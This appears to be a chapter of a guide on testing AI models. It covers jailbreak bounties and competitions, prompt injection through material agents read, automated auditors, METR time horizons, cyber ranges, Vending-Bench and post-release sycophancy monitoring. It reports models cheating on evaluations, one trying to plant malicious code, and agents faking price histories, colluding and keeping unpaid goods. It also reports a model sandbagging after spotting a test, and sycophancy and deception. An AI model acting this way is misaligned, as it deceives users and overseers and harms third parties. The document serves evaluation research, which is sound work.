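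Old attacks are also useful for testing new models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated searches, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this gain may come from training on similar attacks, so new attacks are a harder test.

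### Domain experts

Experts find difficult jailbreaks that larger groups of less specialised testers miss. In one test of Anthropic's filters, participants in a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

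AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it also records how long its experts took to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's protections against biological misuse in ten minutes using a publicly known vulnerability, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second's. These were two of the better cases, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems.

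The time needed to break a model also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that the AISI red team he leads broke in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that reports only the five-hour figure gives a misleading picture of the whole model.

The newest figures are for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says only that AISI often needed "hours", so outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards took longer to break.

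### Competitions and bounties

Competitions attract far more people than any expert team has and can cover many models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with AISI's sponsorship. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The attacks took place in 44 simulated settings, including one where the agent had access to patients' medical records. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break its stated rules. Automated judges graded the attempts quickly, and human experts decided appeals.

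In a month, the participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of these (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers' figure of 12.7% is higher because they divided successes by user sessions, not by attempts. Attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

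The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. With one attack per setting, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings. After ten attacks per setting, most models had broken their rules in nearly all the settings. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks. More capable models were not much safer. In AISI's analysis of the same data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A red team that tests one model for one developer would not see that most models fail after repeated attacks or that capability makes little difference.

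According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since held several rounds of a competition on hidden instructions, most recently in August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on agents as companies sell them.

A bounty can focus red-teaming on a single kind of failure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters that Anthropic had built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and participants' own accounts). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected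 model would give. But the filters would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them too strict to deploy.

Anthropic followed this in February 2025 with a week-long public challenge that used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For the first five days, nobody got past the filters on all eight questions. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so a five-day challenge would have missed all four.

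The bounty also exposed two problems outside the filters. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grader, with answers that earned points for detail but would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Subject experts are better able to notice this. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after a filter had flagged the answer.

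Anthropic ran further bounties on each rebuilt version of its filters. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Version of the filters | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
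| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate fell, but the counts are small. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions for the last two versions, so the comparison is rough.

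People who find a jailbreak outside such a programme may have trouble telling the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Some flaws that outsiders already know about may therefore go unfixed.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a model that tests another model. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns. Petri then scores and summarises the conversation. This lets a small team examine behaviour that can appear without a jailbreak, such as a model deceiving its user during routine work.

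*Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports that Petri's first published test put 14 models through 111 scenarios and found deception, manipulation and attempts at whistleblowing. Some models reported harmless acts as wrongdoing because the scenario contained cues suggesting a scandal. A person looking only for leaks or dangerous instructions would probably have missed this.

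Petri covers many behaviours, so it gives limited information about how common any one is. Bloom, a second tool from Anthropic, measures the frequency and severity of one behaviour that the researcher chooses. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used it to measure four behaviours in 16 models. They also checked that it could distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. According to Kaur, developers rarely publish this kind of check.

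The main weakness of having one model choose the questions and another mark the answers is that both can miss the same thing. Using models from different companies may help. The online guide *Petri* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview, two auditor models ran 362 scenarios and three models from different companies scored the results. The model being tested can also detect that the set-up is artificial. Anthropic has since added an option to run Petri with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use. It has also built Bloom into Petri.

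### Exploration without a fixed list

These methods usually start from a harm that somebody has already named. In open-ended exploration, testers instead let a model act with few constraints and read what it did, looking for anything strange. This is slow, but it can uncover failures that nobody had categorized or scored before.

Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI staff reviewed records of 122 runs by seven models in the institute's own tests of hacking ability and found 19 actions outside the scope of the task. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The test scores would not have revealed this, since they measured whether the models could hack. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow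 an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

The 19 actions don't give a reliable failure rate for ordinary use, because AISI had given the models internet access and turned off their filters against cyber misuse. But once exploration reveals a behaviour, researchers can define it and use a tool like Bloom to measure how often it occurs.

### What the hours are worth

A sceptic might object that red-teaming can only prove that failures exist. AISI breaks every system it tests, so breaking another is weak evidence of how it compares with the others.

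How long a safeguard takes to break is more informative than whether it can be broken. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and tries to make them slow and difficult to find. A safeguard that withstands experts for seven hours will stop many people who could have broken one that lasted ten minutes. AISI's team has broken every system so far, so one it could not break would probably be unusually strong.

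For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs varied by a factor of more than 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the test suite contained roughly 1,500 attacks, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each vulnerable to hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

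AISI, by contrast, often broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI mostly combined jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI's experts searched for new ones with inside information about the safeguards. OpenAI had also worked to block AISI's jailbreaks before the launch. Any estimate of the effort needed to break safeguards should therefore describe the attackers, their access and the version they attacked.

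Estimates of the effort needed to break a system also depend on whose hours a developer counts. In the bounty on Anthropic's final filters, one participant found the one high-risk vulnerability in 30 hours, but the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Counting only the 30 hours leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it understates how much work a typical participant would need. The total includes time spent by people with little skill, and a determined expert might need far less.

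Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others don't have to repeat the work of discovering it. In AISI's ten-minute case, the tester only had to find and apply a known vulnerability. A new jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to discover could become just as easy for the next person to use, unless the developer blocks it first.

### When to stop

A team running a fixed test can stop once the score is precise enough. AISI's open-source tool optstop automates this decision. A red team instead needs to know whether more work would find anything new.

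Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows an answer from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, needs only two numbers:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all findings

Suppose a red team sorts 200 findings by kind, and 30 kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. This is because a finding picked at random from the 200 has a 30/200 chance of being the only one of its kind, which would make it new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of findings, so with 200 findings the estimate is fairly rough, with a typical error of at most about seven percentage points.

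A manager can use this chance to estimate how much work it takes to find a new kind. If each finding takes four hours, a 15% chance means about 27 hours for each new kind. If the team later has 500 findings and only ten kinds that appeared once, the chance is 2% and a new kind takes about 200 hours. The estimate doesn't measure how severe the next finding will be, so whether to continue depends on the potential harm. A team testing for rude replies might stop, while one testing whether a system will help with a pathogen might well continue.

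The calculation assumes that the next finding comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Red-teamers break this assumption whenever they change their approach. Someone who spends a month attacking a model in English may see almost nothing new by the end, then switch to another language and find a new kind of failure every hour. The estimate from the first month applied only to English attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, the organisers added new target behaviours and agent abilities every week, so an estimate from the first week would not have applied to the second.

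A team can reduce this problem by counting the new kinds of failure each approach finds separately. When one approach stops finding new kinds, the team switches to another or brings in different people. The team has better reason to stop when several new approaches in a row have also found little, although an untried one could still work.

The count also depends on how the organisers pay people. If a bounty rewards only the first report of each flaw, participants have little reason to submit duplicates, so nearly every kind will appear only once and the estimate will stay close to 100% however thorough the search has been. If a competition pays by the number of successful attacks, participants can repeat one that works until new kinds look rarer than they are.

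## How are AI agents tested on tasks that take hours or days?

An agent has more chances to make mistakes on a longer task. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the result. It will complete a 10-step task correctly 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Testers who saw only the first ten steps would overestimate how reliably it completes the longer task.

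This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that check their own work. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it finishes the 100-step task 90% of the time. Short tests give an agent few chances to repair mistakes, so two models with the same score on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones.

Long tasks also overfill an agent's memory. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and writes 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The agent can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, roughly a thousandth of that total. The software automatically drops older material, so the agent loses anything it didn't put in its notes. An agent told to make a website faster without changing its appearance might,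 a day later, be trying only to make it faster, a failure known as goal drift. It will also meet obstacles that nobody planned, such as when fixing one bug in a program exposes another.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, tests agents on tasks of many lengths and summarises each agent's results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

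1. Collect tasks. METR uses more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Time people on them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
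3. Set up the agent. Testers try the model on a small separate set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures caused by the set-up.
4. Run the agent six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
5. Fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

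If the curve uses the logarithm of task length, its equation is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also change the result.

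The time horizon measures how hard a task is, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones where each step depends on what the worker has already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

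An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An equal risk of error at every step would not produce this pattern. Giving the agent more attempts won't help with the tasks it always fails.

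### When models outrun the tasks

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. By 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and estimates of their time horizons became much less certain. METR (2026) got very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

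| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

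METR has also warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the data, so the estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 37 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, and 66 hours if β is 0.6. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

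Human completion times for the longest tasks are also unreliable. METR's current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Adding tasks extended the set's usefulness only briefly, since METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated in February.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment covering early 2026 for which METR used several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to rebuild a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can already rebuild some programs that would take a person weeks. METR uses the open-ended challenges because they are still difficult, although their results are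 harder to reduce to a single number and so harder to compare between models.

### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI tests long cyberattacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Its designers built in a 32-step route that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Counting the steps each agent completes lets AISI compare models that never reach the end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with a 96% chance of completing each step would finish all 32 about as often.

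The newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. The agent starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. Its only instruction is to get control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

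AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

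AISI also found from the run records that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how Zero Energy's protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This was a new kind of behaviour, as agents on earlier ranges had mostly applied known techniques.

Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below 78% at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. This bound applies only to Zero Energy, because repeated runs on one network provide little evidence about others.

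Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models appear to connect from inside the network and skip breaking in from outside.

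The router mistake most affects claims about breaking into the network. It affects the comparison between models much less, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will have separate tests for attackers who start outside the network and attackers who already have a foothold.

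Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is hard to tell whether the network's size makes the test easier or harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve them. That is fair for the models' ability on this network, but it is unclear how they would do against a security team that notices them and responds.

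### Running a business for a year

Running a shop, unlike a break-in, has no clear end point. In Vending-Bench 2, made by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine. Over a simulated year it looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refunds and late deliveries. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business. The agent pays $2 a day to operate and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. Its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five or six runs.

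At the end of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, more than the $9,235 its successor Opus 5.5 made, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

Small differences in leaderboard scores mean little. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the stated margins of error are $2,094 and $1,181. A year of trading involves thousands of decisions but counts as only one trial when the score is the final balance.

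Testers also can't always tell from the balance how the agent made its money. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In an earlier version with competing machines, the models started coordinating their prices by email. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it (*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). No one had scripted this behavior, and testers have to read the messages to find it.

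Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested an agent in a real business. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop with real customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model found suppliers, took requests and set prices, but lost money in the first phase as mistakes added up and customers talked it into discounts. Business improved in the second phase, when the shop got a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles. Since all of these changed together, nobody can tell how much the newer model contributed.

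According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, Andon Labs had installed seven physical vending machines in company offices by that month. Real shops are better for finding out what a simulation left out, because real customers do things its designer would not think of. Simulations are better for comparing models, because researchers can't restart a real shop and run the same year with another model.

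### What a low score can mean

A model may fail a long test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers stopped it too early, gave it poor tools or triggered a refusal. The EU Code sets rules on elicitation for this reason. On long tasks, the result depends heavily on how many tokens the agent may use before the test ends, known as its budget.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran the same tests with small and large token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, a larger budget made no difference beyond a certain point. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running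 code or trying an exploit.

A small token budget affects the longest tasks first. AISI found that doubling a task's length in human time multiplies the tokens an agent needs by roughly 1.6 to 2. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer whose safety framework sets a time-horizon limit of, say, eight hours could stay under it by ending the test early.

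Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. This is an average, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Testers can use a token budget for one long run or several short ones. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens. Ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But if the task needs 30 million tokens of continuous work, all ten attempts will fail, while a single run of 100 million might succeed. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. A hacker knows immediately when a password opens an account, but a shop owner with ten business plans doesn't know which is best.

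Reading what the agent did makes tool problems and refusals easier to find. AISI found both among the reasons for failure when it analysed 6,390 records of its own tests. A model may also do badly because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper about Vending-Bench and suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of an exam. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, so its rank probably reflects this caution more than any lack of business ability.

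Readers need to know a model's token budget to judge its score. AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how success changes with each. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to complete harder tasks. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Some public benchmarks already report how long a run takes and what it costs. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) covers a set of 30 programming tasks. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 40% of them, and the full set took 70.7 hours and cost $1,575. In September, GPT-6 Astra had completed 28%, and the full set took 7.9 hours and cost $376. The cost per completed task was about $131 for Sonnet and $45 for GPT-6 Astra. The margins of error on the two success rates overlap, so the benchmark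 gives better evidence of a difference in cost than in ability.

### What long tests cost

Running the model often costs less than building the test. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

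The roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation should take about a day, but a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR can't easily skip that review, since it has found cheating in long runs that looked successful. Two weeks is half the testing period that the EU Code suggests. METR also lacks the staff to test every model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

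Human baselines are expensive for long tasks. If a task takes a professional a 40-hour week and testers pay three people $100 an hour to complete it, that task costs $12,000 and a set of 30 costs $360,000, not counting failed attempts. METR understandably relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks, but errors in those estimates carry over into the time horizon it calculates.

Developers with limited money can save the long runs for models that do well on cheaper tests. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from results at smaller ones. This could work where scores rise smoothly, but it would be risky for a range like Zero Energy, where one model failed every time and its successor succeeded every time.

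### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics say success on these tests exaggerates how useful agents are in real jobs. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that no program can grade. METR accepts much of this, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. The people whose times METR used to measure task length also started each task without background knowledge. A task listed as two hours would therefore take a new freelancer roughly that long, but someone who knows the project might need much less.

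The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model that broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. The tasks were work that somebody needed done, though Epoch is only one employer and research may be unusually hard to delegate.

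AI companies already use agents for a lot of real engineering. For its risk assessment, METR collected information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on how they use agents internally. It concluded that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, staying hidden and anticipating an opponent. METR has also found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other fields, though from very different starting points.

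How much the objection matters depends on the test's purpose. An employer who reads an 11-hour time horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work will probably be disappointed. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks has less reason to discount the result, because an agent looking for software flaws can easily check its own progress. They should discount it more for attacks that depend on avoiding a security team, since the weaknesses METR found include staying hidden and anticipating an opponent.

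## Why test a model again after its release?

A test result applies to one version of a model, with a particular set of tools and token budget, on the day of the test. After release, the developer updates the model. Customers connect it to their email or their company's code and write their own instructions for it. Computing gets cheaper, so people let agents run for longer. Attackers publish new jailbreaks, and ordinary users find uses that no tester thought of.

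| What changes | Repeat test most likely to catch it | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | A regression suite, meaning the same tests on every version to see whether anything got worse | Failures that nobody has written a test for |
| Customers add tools and instructions | A new test whenever the set-up changes | Set-ups that the developer never sees |
| People give agents larger budgets | A test on a calendar, with a larger budget each time | Growth between two dates |
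| Attackers learn | A test on a calendar, with the newest attacks as well as the old ones | Attacks that are still secret |
| People use the model in new ways | A regular sample of real use | Rare failures, and use that the developer can't observe |

A change can trigger a test only if somebody notices it. The developer knows when it ships an update but may not hear about a jailbreak circulating on a forum. Larger budgets are also easy to miss, even though AISI's cyber tests showed that they let an unchanged model complete much longer tasks.

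Testing on a fixed schedule catches problems that arise after release, but with a delay. If a problem is equally likely to arise on any day, a developer that tests every six months will take three months on average to find it, and one that tests monthly will take about two weeks. Both figures assume that the tests can detect the problem.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

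OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had run. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Safety tests mainly covered help that a malicious user could get, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users tried the update while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage.

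None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good scores and satisfied users, and released the model.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so rewarding high ratings can train a model to agree. The trial with users counted the same ratings, so it was a poor test for this problem.

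The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

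Another month of the same tests would probably not have helped, because they did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI's best warning came from the testers' impressions, and it had no firm rule for acting on them. Developers have since begun comparing sycophancy between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy and most other measures, with a few minor regressions.

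### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Short tests are bad at detecting this weakness.

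Long conversations would be riskier even without this degradation, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 500 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. Degradation also raises the chance for each reply. To measure degradation, testers can make the same request at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 500, and compare the answers.

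OpenAI had tested its models' answers about suicide before release. In August, it did not say whether it had tested answers late in long conversations, or how often they failed there. Some of its remedies were changes to the product. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI later let users name a trusted contact, who may be told if the user seems to need support.

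OpenAI also changed its tests. By October, it had built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because the model was likely to fail on them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on this set. On a separate set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases.

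OpenAI picked hard cases, so these percentages don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also depend on judgements that experts dispute. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A score can rise by half only if it starts at 67% or lower, so either the May test was much harder than the October one or the models had become worse in between. A harder test is more likely, and OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable. But without the newer models' results on the October test, outsiders can't tell how much safer long conversations have become.

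The May update also dealt with warning signs spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can now keep short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in a later chat. A test that begins every conversation with an empty history can't check whether this works.

### Monitoring real use and protecting privacy

Developers need to examine real conversations to find failures like these, but people tell chatbots things they would not want a company's staff to read. Automated systems can do most of the reading instead. Some search for a problem the developer has already defined. OpenAI used this approach to estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people.

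The rarer a problem is, the more false alarms a detector raises for each real case it finds. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a detector finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. It would flag about 1,090 messages in a million, and about 92% of them would be false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress.

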